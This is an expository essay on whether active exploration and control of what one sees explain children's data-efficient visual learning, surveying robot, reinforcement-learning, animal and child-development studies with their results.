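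### Watching a toy and pressing its buttons

Acting can also provide information that no amount of watching would. For example, a toy might have a light and a buzzer. Both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, and each is on alone 10% of the time.

The light might control the buzzer, with the two matching 80% of the time, or the buzzer might control the light in the same way. A hidden motor might instead control both, with the light and the buzzer each matching the motor about 89% of the time. All three mechanisms produce exactly the same percentages, so nobody could tell them apart from snapshots alone, even with an infinite number of them.

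If the child can switch each part on herself, the mechanisms make different predictions:

| Mechanism | Buzzer on after she switches on the light | Light on after she switches on the buzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Light controls buzzer | 80% | 50% |
| Buzzer controls light | 50% | 80% |
| Hidden motor controls both | 50% | 50% |

Her action, which researchers call an intervention, disconnects the light from whatever usually controls it. If the buzzer still tends to follow, the light must affect it.

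A continuous video would contain more clues than the snapshots. If the buzzer always started just after the light, it could hardly be causing the light, though a hidden motor might still switch them on one after the other. Somebody has to intervene, but it need not be the learner, so the child could also learn by watching her brother press the buttons. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about scientific papers in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, since readers can learn from the results of experiments that other people ran.

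This argument is strongest for learning how things work. A child can probably learn to recognise a buzzer without knowing what sets it off.

### Knowing how the camera moved

When the image of a cup slides to the left, the cup may have moved, the viewer may have turned her head, or both. The shift she sees is the sum of the two effects. A network given only the video has to separate them from that one measurement, although the background often helps it estimate the camera's movement. A child who feels her neck turn can predict how the view should change and attribute the rest of the shift to the cup.

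A learner's sense of its own movement can also take the place of labels. In *Learning to See by Moving*, Agrawal, Carreira and Malik (2015) trained a network on about 20,000 frames from a car's camera to work out how the car had moved between pairs of frames. They then tested the network's features on 397 kinds of scene, with 20 labelled examples of each. A simple classifier using these features reached at best 12.4% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for features from a network trained on 20,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. Information about movement was about as useful as labels for the same number of pictures, even though the driving footage was much less varied. A network trained on a million labelled photographs reached 37.6%.

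Agrawal and colleagues also trained a network on the same footage using slowness, without information about the car's movements. To test object recognition, they gave each network 20 labelled photographs per ImageNet category and allowed five guesses per test image. The movement-trained network was right 15.8% of the time, the one trained with slowness 14.9%, and one with no earlier training 14.1%. The benefit was larger in an artificial test with handwritten digits that the researchers shifted and rotated. A network that first learned to identify these movements misread 3.6% of digits after training on 300 labels, while one with no earlier training misread 4.5% after training on 1,000.

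In *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015), Dinesh Jayaraman and Kristen Grauman trained a network's features to change predictably when the camera turns, so that a given turn always has the same kind of effect on them. Training for slowness instead encourages the features to stay the same. Jayaraman and Grauman criticised the field for learning from "disembodied" collections of images, which lack the physical context of the original experience.

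In the car experiment, the network was trained with information about how the camera moved, but it did not control where the camera went. Agrawal and colleagues suggested active exploration as a next step. Their results support the value of sensing one's own movements, which is only part of what control gives a child.

A recent counting experiment shows that even this part is easy to misjudge. Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, recorded a robot arm with a camera on its wrist as the arm visited up to ten objects in turn. They trained one network on the images and the arm's joint positions, and others on the images alone. With a tenth of the data, the network with joint positions counted correctly 96.8% of the time, compared with 60.6% for one trained on images alone.

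But these networks had already trained on ImageNet, which helped the first and harmed the second. Without that training, the first scored 90.1% and the second 75 to 78%. More importantly, the benefit did not depend on correct information about the arm. When Shangguan and colleagues shuffled the joint positions so that they no longer matched the images, the scores were 96.6% with ImageNet training and 90.2% without it. They conclude that having to predict joint positions, even wrong ones, usefully constrained the network.

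Another possible explanation is that the network with joint positions processed the visits one at a time and had a memory, which suits counting, while the image-only networks classified a single picture or averaged several. All of these networks learned from recordings, so none chose what to look at.

### Why surprise is not enough

To choose well, a learner needs a way to estimate how useful an observation will be before making it. A standard measure is expected information gain, the amount by which the learner expects an action to reduce its uncertainty:

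EIG(a) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | o, a)]

Here θ is the unknown the learner is estimating, a is the action, o is the resulting observation, and E is an average over the observations the action might produce. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits.

If the cup's threshold is equally likely to be in any of 100 small intervals, the toddler starts with log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of uncertainty. At 0.5, the cup is as likely to fall as not, so a try there gives her 1 bit. A try at 0.9 gives only 0.47 bits, because she can already be fairly sure that the cup will fall. No yes-or-no answer can provide more than 1 bit on average, so she needs at least seven tries. The search for the leaky cup starts with the same uncertainty, but filling the first cup provides only 0.08 bits. A learner can therefore use expected information gain to choose a question and to judge whether any question would teach her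 much.

A neural network has millions of weights, which makes the exact calculation impractical. A tempting shortcut is to seek surprise by rewarding a robot whenever it predicts badly. The trouble with this becomes clear if we write the same quantity another way:

EIG(a) = H(o | a) − E[H(o | θ, a)]

The first term measures how unpredictable the observation is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew θ. A robot that seeks surprise uses only the first term.

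Suppose the robot finds a television showing random static. It can never predict the next frame, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching. But knowing everything about televisions would not make the static more predictable, so the two terms are equal and the expected information gain is zero. Researchers call this trap the noisy-television problem. Leaves blowing in the wind could trap a robot in much the same way.

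One remedy is to train several networks on the same data and explore where their predictions differ. The predictions differ on things the networks have not yet learned, but after seeing enough static, the networks should all predict the same average grey. Another remedy is to reward a prediction error only when it is larger than usual for that situation.

### Robots that choose their own movements

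Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, used disagreement between networks' predictions to guide soft robots, whose flexible bodies are hard to model. In one simulation, a boneless arm had to learn how its body would respond to forces. It planned movements into states where its networks' predictions differed most. For comparison, another arm chose its forces at random.

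The researchers then tested the resulting models on 17,451 changes of state from movements towards targets throughout the arm's reach. The model that learned from active exploration had an error about 4.6 times lower. With five times as much data, the random explorer came close to the other methods at reaching a nearby target, but it remained well behind at reaching a distant one.

The random arm did so badly because its forces tended to cancel out. It rarely moved far from its resting position, so it had few chances to learn about large bends. This makes it a rather weak comparison, because random forces that lasted longer would probably have taken the arm to many more places without any estimate of what it still needed to learn. The experiment shows that a learner needs data from its whole range of movement, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing intelligently.

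Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) included a stronger comparison in *Learning to See through Action*. They tested whether a simulated robot arm could improve its own vision through its choice of actions. A fixed camera filmed the arm while one network learned to compress and rebuild the images. A second network, a simple world model, learned to predict how the image would change after each action.

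The researchers gave the arm different rewards. It could seek pictures that the first network rebuilt badly, changes that the second network predicted badly, or both. In an adjusted version, the reward for bad predictions was roughly

max(0, log e − log b)

where e is the prediction error and b is the error that the robot has come to expect in that situation. On static, e would usually be close to b, so the reward would be small. Zarifis and colleagues introduced this adjustment mainly to stop the arm from earning rewards with large, jerky movements.

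After 10 million steps, they tested the vision network on 3,000 new pictures of the arm in random positions.

| What the robot sought | Error in rebuilding pictures (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movements) | 4.08 |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 3.24 |
| Unpredictable changes | 3.12 |
| Both | 3.02 |
| Both, with the adjusted reward | 2.77 |

The best method reduced the error by 14.5% compared with seeking unfamiliar pictures alone. Its advantage in data was larger. It needed only about 4 million steps to reach the accuracy that the other method reached after 10 million. This is one of the few experiments that directly measure how much data a better choice of actions can save. Both methods explored actively, so the saving came from better choices rather than just from more movement.

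The benefit remained when the researchers added objects to the scene. The robot with the adjusted reward moved objects by more than five centimetres 18% more often than the robot that sought only unfamiliar pictures, and its network's error was 17% lower on the parts of the picture that showed objects.

However, rebuilding pictures of a robot arm is very different from recognising a cup, and Zarifis and colleagues have not yet tested whether the features are useful for other tasks. The robot also could not look around, because its camera stayed still.

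### Asking for help in the right place

Choosing what to ask for matters most when labels or demonstrations are hard to get. In *Embodied Active Learning under Limited Annotation and Navigation Budget for Object Detection* (Crassous, Kabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot explored unfamiliar houses. In each of ten rounds, it took 400 steps and then requested labels for 20 of its pictures.

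The robot looked for disagreements between consecutive frames. If its detector finds a mug in one frame but not in the next, and the same part of the room is visible in both, at least one of the results is probably wrong. The robot used these disagreements to plan its route and choose pictures. With the same number of steps and labelled pictures, its detector was more accurate than those that learned from randomly selected pictures, the most crowded pictures, or pictures whose objects the detector was least sure how to classify. Links between consecutive frames can therefore help a learner find its mistakes as well as learn which views belong together.

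But the pictures the robot chose contained an average of about 53 labelled objects per round, while randomly chosen pictures contained only 14, so part of the benefit may have come from having more labels. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the most crowded pictures contained about 103 objects per round and were still less useful than the robot's choices. In recordings from a real robot, the numbers were much closer, at about 76 and 63 objects, and the advantage over random selection was smaller. Crassous and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to the simpler room and the smaller budget.

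*RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied demonstrations instead of labels. It started with a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and that completed 59.8% of its attempts at ten simulated household tasks. While the network worked, another program predicted when it needed help, and an expert demonstrated how to finish the task from that point. For comparison, the expert also gave the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the beginning.

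After training on the old data plus the new demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 72.4% of attempts if the new demonstrations began where it needed help, and in 60.2% if they were passive, meaning they began at the start of the task. The passive demonstrations had hardly any effect, probably because they mostly repeated parts of the task the robot could already do.

This result depends on how the software rescales the robot's positions and movements before training, which it does using averages from the data. The large difference appeared when Karli and Fitzgerald recalculated these averages to include the new demonstrations. With the original averages, the scores were 61.6% and 60.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Karli and Fitzgerald suggest that the old averages kept the robot from adapting to the new data. They also report each network's best score from several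 points in training, which can make scores higher than they would be on a fresh test.

Well-chosen data are not enough on their own, either. When the robot trained only on the new demonstrations from difficult moments, its success rate fell to 28.4%. On the five tasks that the demonstrations were meant to improve, it succeeded once in 250 attempts. Difficult moments are a narrow set of experiences, and the network forgot most of what it had learned before. Replaying the old data prevented this, as it did for networks that learned from video in order.

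### Learning from one's own mistakes

In these experiments, the learner's choices often help in two ways at once. They may produce data that would be useful to any learner, and they may also expose the learner's own mistakes. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) separated these effects in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a yoked design modelled on the kitten experiment.

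One experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. One program played Atari video games while its passive twin learned from the same experience in the same order. The twins had the same design but different random starting weights. Across 57 games, the passive twin generally failed to learn to play well, even though the same data were good enough for the active twin to learn from.

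Both programs learn to estimate how many points each possible action will eventually earn, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. If the active program overrates jumping off a ledge, it jumps, loses a life and lowers its estimate. But the passive twin might overrate walking into a wall, which the active program rarely does. The data then contain little to correct this mistake, and the twin repeats it when it plays. On average, the twins preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations.

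Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a program that already played well, including its weights. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to train on the resulting data. In all but the easiest games, the copy soon got worse. More training on another program's data does not necessarily help, because errors can grow wherever the data have gaps.

The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the twin's data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. The gap also shrank when the active program took more random actions, since the data then covered more of the moves that program would normally avoid.

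Since both twins received the same data, the active program's advantage must have come from seeing the consequences of its own errors. When the passive twin learned to copy the active program's estimates for every action, including actions not taken, the gap became much smaller and in some games closed, so the passive twin had mainly been missing information about untried actions. But this is evidence about learning to act. A network that learns to recognise cups from video doesn't need that information, because it doesn't have to predict what other actions would have led to.

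Zarifis and colleagues could separate the two benefits in their experiment by giving their best robot's recordings to a new network that didn't help collect them.

### Learning to act from recordings

Other programs have learned to act from recordings without the problem that Ostrovski and colleagues found. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to experiment by watching an expert solve puzzles, training it only to imitate the expert's actions. Each puzzle contained five variables that affected one another in unknown ways. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects and then chose the best way to raise a particular variable.

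In the training puzzles, variable D never affected variable E. The network then acted for itself in puzzles where D had the strongest effect on E. It discovered this new relationship by experimenting and used it to achieve close to the best possible reward. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five marked as relevant, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

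The network trained passively, but it had to intervene in each new puzzle to find out how the variables were connected. The recordings it trained on included an expert's experiments as well as observations. The network had an unlimited supply of these recordings, so the study doesn't show that passive learning is efficient. Lampinen and colleagues also say that active learning can be substantially more effective.

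Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took learning from recordings much further. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. When tested, it found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29%.

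Dreamer 4 first learned a world model that predicts what will appear on the screen after each action. It then practised inside this model, where it could learn from the predicted results of its own mistakes. The researchers also discouraged it from straying too far from how people played, which kept it away from situations that the recordings barely covered. Practising inside the model helped most with the hardest items. A program that only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts, even though it started from a large model already trained on images and language.

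Dreamer 4 needed surprisingly little data on what the players pressed. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all the video but included the players' actions for only part of it. They scored how accurately each version predicted the effects of actions, from 0% for a model trained without actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85% on one measure of picture quality and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%. The model learned most of what it knew about the game from video alone, and a small amount of video with recorded actions was enough to connect that knowledge to the controls.

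This is strong evidence that a learner does not have to collect its own data, but much weaker evidence that activity is unnecessary, because the recordings came from people playing the game. The players had already done the exploring for Dreamer 4, as an older brother might for a toddler. They walked up to trees, chopped them down and turned the wood into tools, and the video shows what happened each time. An unattended camera in a Minecraft forest could film for 2,541 hours without showing how to make a pickaxe.

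An earlier program in the same series explored Minecraft for itself, without any human recordings. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every version that the researchers trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps. At the game's usual 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours, or a little over half as much play as Dreamer 4 watched. But this does not show that exploring saves data, because finding a diamond at some point during training is easier than finding one within an hour in a new world, and the two programs also differed in other ways.

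A fairer test would compare three copies of the same world model, each trained on an equal amount of footage from a different source, either skilled players, a program that presses keys at random or a camera that nobody controls.

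## Do children and animals learn better when they control what they see?

The yoked design that Ostrovski and colleagues used with Atari programs comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. Two kittens saw much the same things, but only one controlled where they went. The result is still the best-known evidence that learners benefit from controlling what they see, but later work supports a narrower interpretation.

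### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein built a round chamber with striped walls and a bar that pivoted on a post in the centre. One kitten walked around in a harness at one end of the bar. Another rode in a basket at the other end, and the machinery moved the basket to match the walking kitten's steps and turns. In the main group, each pair lived in the dark until the active kitten was strong enough to pull its partner, at 8 to 12 weeks old. After that, they spent three hours a day in the lit chamber.

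If somebody lowers a normal kitten towards a table, it stretches out its paws before it touches the surface. The active kittens learned to do this, but their passive partners had not learned it after the same number of hours in the light. The researchers also tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a floor just beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. The active kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive kittens chose the two sides about equally often.

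The passive kittens probably didn't fail the cliff test just because riding had made them timid or slow. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a 1970 follow-up in which each kitten saw through one eye while it moved itself and through the other while it rode. Later, the same kitten passed the cliff test with the eye from its active sessions and failed with the other.

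It is harder to say what the passive kittens lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) discusses the objection that the kittens may have seen the drop but not learned how to move in response. Another of Held and Hein's experiments fits this idea. Kittens that never saw their own paws while growing up could walk by sight and stretch their legs towards a surface, but they couldn't aim a paw accurately. An animal can apparently see well in other ways but be unable to guide one kind of movement by sight.

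In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues tested whether the passive kittens had just been bored. One group of kittens sat in stationary carts and watched toy cars race around a track. Kittens in another group could start their own go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Neither group could walk during these sessions, yet both later distinguished the shallow side of the cliff from the deep side. Kittens that had spent the same amount of time in the light with nothing to hold their attention did not.

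Walk and colleagues concluded that attention matters and walking doesn't. But the kittens that watched the cars moved their heads often, and sideways head movements reveal depth through parallax. Bermejo and colleagues therefore think these small movements may have helped, and that the kittens would soon have lost interest if they couldn't move their heads.

Passive riding may also have done some harm. A kitten in the basket could move its legs, but those movements had no consistent relation to what it saw. In the 1970 follow-up, kittens that had ridden passively before they were allowed to walk needed more hours to learn to stretch out their paws than kittens that had always walked. A modern version with mice has the same problem. Pairs of mice stood on large balls in front of screens, and one mouse's running controlled what both saw. The visual cortex of the passive mice developed poorly,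 but Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that these mice could still move, and their movements didn't match what their screens showed. This mismatch, rather than the lack of control, might have caused their deficit.

The kitten carousel experiment is still good evidence that animals learn to guide their steps by sight more easily when their own movements change what they see. It has little bearing on how a child learns to recognise a cup, because none of the tests required the kittens to recognise anything.

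### Short arms and large toys

Controlling what she sees might help a child learn to recognise objects mainly by giving her better images of them. A toy 10 centimetres wide spans about 28 degrees of a toddler's view when she holds it 20 centimetres from her eyes. To a parent sitting 60 centimetres from the toy, it spans less than 10 degrees and covers about a ninth of the area. Because toddlers have short arms, the toy they are holding often fills much of their view and hides the others. Their head movements also tend to make the toy they are attending to more visible.

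In 2018, Sven Bambach and colleagues tested whether toddlers' views of objects make better training data than their parents' views. Toddlers and their parents wore head cameras and eye trackers while they played together with a set of toys. The researchers trained networks to recognise the toys, using either the toddlers' views or the parents'. The networks trained on the toddlers' views did better on separate pictures of the same toys. Those views included many large, clear images of each toy and a greater variety of unusual images.

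Unlike a yoked design, this comparison can reveal a benefit of collecting better data, because the networks were passive and only the source of their pictures differed. However, the parents also chose where to look and what to pick up, so the result may be due more to the toddlers' much smaller bodies and shorter arms than to good choices. The experiment also tested recognition of toys that were in the training pictures, whereas toddlers need to recognise new examples of familiar objects, such as a cup they haven't seen before.

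### What babies choose to investigate

Babies sometimes seem to explore in ways that would help them learn. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds either an ordinary event or an apparently impossible one, such as a toy car passing through a solid wall. Babies who had seen the impossible event then spent more time exploring the car than a new toy. How they explored it also suited what they had seen. Those who had watched the car pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had watched it hang in the air tended to drop it.

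These babies seemed to be testing the property that had surprised them, which is more useful than staring at whatever is unpredictable, as the robot in front of a noisy television did. But Stahl and Feigenson measured learning only in a separate experiment, in which an adult demonstrated that the object made a sound, so they did not measure what babies learned by banging and dropping. Babies learned about the sound better after an impossible event than after an ordinary one. This is evidence that surprise improves learning from a demonstration, which doesn't require babies to control the toy.

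Researchers have tested the effect of action more directly by giving babies an ability they hadn't yet developed. Three-month-olds are poor at grasping, so Amy Needham and colleagues (2002) gave them Velcro mittens that stuck to toys. After about two weeks of short daily sessions, these babies explored objects more than untrained babies of the same age. Later studies reported that such training also helped babies understand what other people were reaching for.

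However, the trained babies had also spent more time playing with toys and with attentive parents, and the original experiment could not separate these benefits from the benefit of acting. Some later studies added groups of babies who watched or felt toys that a parent moved. In a 2021 critical appraisal, Linda van den Berg and Gustaf Gredebäck found the evidence from sticky mittens mixed and open to other explanations. The mittens may well encourage babies to reach, but it is much less certain that babies learn to see or understand more by using them than by watching.

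### Active and yoked adults

Adults can follow instructions, which makes it easier to give two people the same views. In 1999, Karin Harman, Keith Humphrey and Melvyn Goodale asked people to study unfamiliar three-dimensional objects on a screen. Some turned the objects themselves, and others watched recordings of those turns. People later recognised objects faster if they had turned them.

Differences in attention might explain this result. Bermejo and colleagues recall an experiment in which they moved blindfolded volunteers' arms towards the source of a sound. One volunteer reported being practically asleep, while another had followed every movement closely, and the researchers couldn't tell the difference by watching them. If people who control an object also tend to concentrate harder, an interesting film might bring some of the same benefit.

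Froese and Ortiz-Garin used touch to try to match the active and passive experience more closely. Two blindfolded people sat on opposite sides of a box, each with a hand on a device that vibrated more strongly when it passed near an object. A bar joined the devices, so when the active person slid one, the passive person's hand mirrored the movement and felt the same vibrations. Both then judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider. Across 35 pairs, with 60 trials per pair, there was no evidence that the active person did better. In an earlier study, pairs felt three-dimensional shapes through linked styluses. The active people did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

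The touch experiment tested judgement more than learning, because nobody told the participants whether their answers were right. Several also said they had solved the task without forming any impression of objects in space. The experiment still weakens the idea that people always perceive better when they move themselves.

Control has a clearer benefit when people have to work out a rule. In 2014, Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis taught people to sort shapes into two categories. Some participants designed each example and then learned its category. Others received random examples, and a yoked group received the same examples that the first group had designed. When the rule depended on one feature, such as size, participants who designed their own examples learned better than either of the other groups.

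Markant and Gureckis attribute this benefit to how well the examples test the learner's current guess. Suppose one person suspects that the boundary lies near a size of 6 and asks about 5.8 and 6.2. She learns a lot from the answers. Her yoked partner may suspect that the angle of a line matters, and two shapes of nearly the same size don't test that idea. When the rule combined size and angle, designing examples gave no comparable benefit. If the benefit came only from greater attention, it should have appeared with both kinds of rule.

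The passive Atari programs had a similar problem, because they learned from experience that corrected the active program's mistakes rather than their own. A child who watches her sister stack cups sees the answers to her sister's questions, which may not be the questions she has herself.

### Choosing the route and moving the legs

Control can mean choosing what happens or moving one's own body. *Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability* (Farran, Critten and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that separated the two. Six-year-olds searched for things in several places, either walking or sitting in a pushchair, and either choosing their own route or following somebody else's. Choosing the route mattered more for their later searches than walking did.

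Held's experiments on adults suggest that controlling what they see is not enough for people to adapt to a change in their vision. People wore prism goggles that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around adapted to the shift, but those who rode in a wheelchair did not, even if they controlled the wheelchair themselves.

The tasks probably explain the difference. To remember where things are, a learner has to keep track of a route, and choosing the route may help. Correcting one's steps while looking through a prism requires information about those steps, but even then walking may not be essential. According to Bermejo and colleagues, several laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field thought self-produced movement helped but was not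 necessary.

### Children who have never crawled

The strongest evidence against the claim that children learn better when they control what they see comes from children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with type 2 of the disease can usually sit, but without treatment they never crawl or walk. If moving around were essential for learning about space, they should be far behind.

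James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer tested this in 2003 with 14 such children, aged 20 to 36 months. An object moved out of sight among three hiding places, and the child had to find it. The children with the disease did significantly better than healthy children of the same age. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews this experiment and two others. In one, an object lay under a cup on a tray, and the experimenter turned the tray 180 degrees. Twelve children with the disease found the object as often as healthy children did. In the other, children with the disease understood spatial words as well as healthy children and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind". None of the children with the disease in these studies had ever crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair.

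The children's better searching doesn't necessarily mean that they understood space better. They took longer to begin their first reach, and Rivière and Lécuyer suggest that they paid more attention to the task. Weak arms may also discourage hasty answers, since healthy toddlers in a 2008 study by the same researchers did better on this kind of search when they wore weights on their arms. For the argument here, though, it is enough that the children did at least as well as healthy children on all three tasks.

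Type 1, which is more severe, begins in the first six months of life, and untreated children never sit without support. In *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021) tested 22 children with type 1, aged 3 to 11, with visual puzzles that required choosing the missing piece of a pattern. An examiner pointed to each option in turn, and the children answered yes or no by moving their eyes or eyebrows or by making sounds. Their median IQ was 120 (the average is 100), and the more severely disabled children scored as well as the others. The 13 children who completed a grammar test scored in the normal range.

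The study included only children who were medically stable and had a reliable way to answer yes or no, which probably excluded some who would have scored lower. Results were less encouraging in a wider review of 23 studies, *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026). Intelligence was largely normal in the milder types, but weaknesses in mental speed, working memory and language were frequent. In one study of 16 children with types 1 to 3, the average IQ was 102, but 73% had a disorder of spoken language. Results for type 1 varied greatly. When 12 untreated children with type 1 matched pictures by looking at them, they made more mistakes and took longer than healthy children.

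Newer treatments let many children with type 1 live longer and move more. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) tested 32 treated toddlers and found that 14 had below-average cognitive scores. The scores correlated with how well the children used their hands (0.65), but not significantly with their overall strength and movement. This might mean that handling objects helps a child's mind develop more than moving around does.

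There are at least two other explanations. Tests for toddlers often involve handling objects, so weak hands can lower a score directly. The disease may also affect the brain, since brain cells use the protein that these children lack. Children treated before they have symptoms tend to do better, and in *Longitudinal developmental profile of newborns and toddlers treated for spinal muscular atrophy* six of seven such children had average cognitive scores. But early treatment also improves movement, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

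Other disabilities raise the same difficulty. Farran and colleagues tested 53 children with physical disabilities, most of whom had cerebral palsy, which results from early brain damage. The children did about as well on two route-finding tasks as their general non-verbal ability would predict. Wheelchair users did somewhat worse than predicted at mentally rotating pictures, though the statistical evidence for this was marginal. The cause might be either restricted movement or brain damage.

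### The control that remains

Defenders of the control claim can reply that a child who can't walk can still usually decide what to look at and for how long, and can ask for things. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that children with type 2 become skilled at getting their caregivers to act for them, and that this may give them the information other children get by exploring. A girl who asks her father to turn a cup round sees the back of it when she wants to. These children's early command of spatial words fits this account, because such words are unusually useful to them.

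One animal experiment supports the idea that control of gaze matters. In 1979, Hein and colleagues reported that kittens with a surgically immobilised eye failed to learn to guide their movements by sight through that eye, even though they could walk around in the light. The surgery also affected the eye's view in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing where to look. But the passive riders in the carousel, the kittens that watched toy cars and the children who can't crawl could all still move their eyes, which gave them some control over what they saw.

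This reply defends the control claim only by weakening it. If looking and asking are enough, then crawling, walking and handling objects are useful ways to get information but not necessary ones. The weaker claim is also harder to test, because no ethical experiment could take away a child's control of her gaze for months.

### How much does control save?

Most of these experiments compare scores after a fixed amount of experience, so they don't measure how much less experience learners need when they control what they see. The carousel experiment suggests how long the effect lasted, because the passive kittens passed the tests within 48 hours after Held and Hein let them move freely in a lit room. The kittens therefore learned very little about guiding their steps by sight from hours of passive riding, compared with two days of ordinary movement.

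Crawling may speed up some spatial learning by weeks or months. After finding a toy in one place several times, young babies tend to search there again even when they have just seen somebody hide it elsewhere. They usually stop making this mistake at around 12 months. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière cite a study in which babies of eight and a half months did better if they could already crawl or had used a baby walker. In another study, younger babies showed the advantage only after at least four weeks of moving around. These are correlations, and babies who crawl early may be ahead for other reasons. The lead may not last, either, because the age at which children began to walk did not predict their spatial memory at ages four and six, although how much they explored did.

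Controlling what they see seems to help the youngest children least when they memorise objects. In 2019, Azzurra Ruggeri and colleagues asked children aged 5 to 11 to memorise 64 pictured objects. The children chose the order and timing for half of the objects and watched an earlier participant's choices for the rest. They remembered more of the objects they had controlled, but the difference was fairly small at age five and reached the adult level only at about eight.

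That weakens the case that control explains why toddlers need so little data. But planning how to study a set of pictures takes years to learn, whereas one-year-olds routinely turn a cup to see its other side. A better test for toddlers would let one child handle a new object while another watched the same views, then measure how many minutes each needed to recognise it from an unfamiliar angle.

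## What else could explain why children learn from so little?

Children differ from vision networks in more than continuous video and active exploration. They inherit a very large brain shaped by evolution, and other people talk to them. To find out how much these differences matter, it helps to know first whether the gap comes from the data or the learner. The clearest test is to give an animal and a network the same input, which researchers can do with newborn chicks.

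### Raising a network like a chick

In 2013, Justin Wood raised chicks with a single virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. A week later, the chicks could tell it from an unfamiliar object across 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new.

For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video game engine. A virtual chick walked to random places with its gaze on the object, then turned its head in all directions. Its camera took 80,000 small pictures, ten a second. The researchers used them to train vision transformers, which start with few assumptions about how pictures are organised. The models learned to represent pictures from the same 300 milliseconds in similar ways, without labels or edited copies of the pictures.

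When a linear probe learned from labelled pictures of both objects in 11 of the viewpoint ranges, the transformers matched or beat the chicks on the remaining range. They still matched the chicks when the probe learned from only one range.

But the chicks had no labels, so Pandey and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They trained a decoder to redraw pictures of the first object from the transformer's features, then tested it on both objects. They counted a result as correct if the decoder redrew the first object more accurately than the second. It was correct 62.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

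The networks were trained on 80,000 pictures, equal to a little over two hours of looking at a rate of ten pictures a second. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time takes in about 3 million pictures in a week. But the networks went through their pictures 100 times, for a total of 8 million views.

### Did the networks need time?

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested convolutional networks on the same task. These networks have more built-in structure, because they look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Five methods that ignored time scored between 68.5% and 82.6% with an 18-layer network. The researchers also varied the number of layers:

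| Network | Learned from | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | neighbouring frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | edited copies of single pictures | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | edited copies of single pictures | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The smallest network began close to chance, and temporal links were enough for it to learn the task. But the network with the best score didn't use them, so the task doesn't require them. That network did rely on engineers to blur its pictures and change their colours, which nobody did for the chicks.

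A harder test can be read as evidence that networks need to see training frames in order. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) tested whether networks raised with one object would group new objects by shape or by colour. In the largest transformer, objects of the same shape had an average similarity of 0.82, and objects of the same colour had 0.03. When the researchers shuffled the training frames, the scores became 0.21 and 0.60. Convolutional networks also failed the test after shuffling.

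However, the shuffled networks still had to treat successive frames as related, so shuffling gave them misleading links, which is worse than giving them none. The researchers also tried two methods that ignored time. Neither fully learned to group by shape, but those methods differed in other ways too.

Even with correct links, transformers trained on adults' head-camera video grouped objects by colour unless the researchers altered the colours, turned some pictures grey or passed the video through an artificial retina. The simplest retina that worked kept colour only in a small central area, roughly as human eyes do. The inherited structure of the eye may therefore give children some of the benefit that engineers get by editing pictures.

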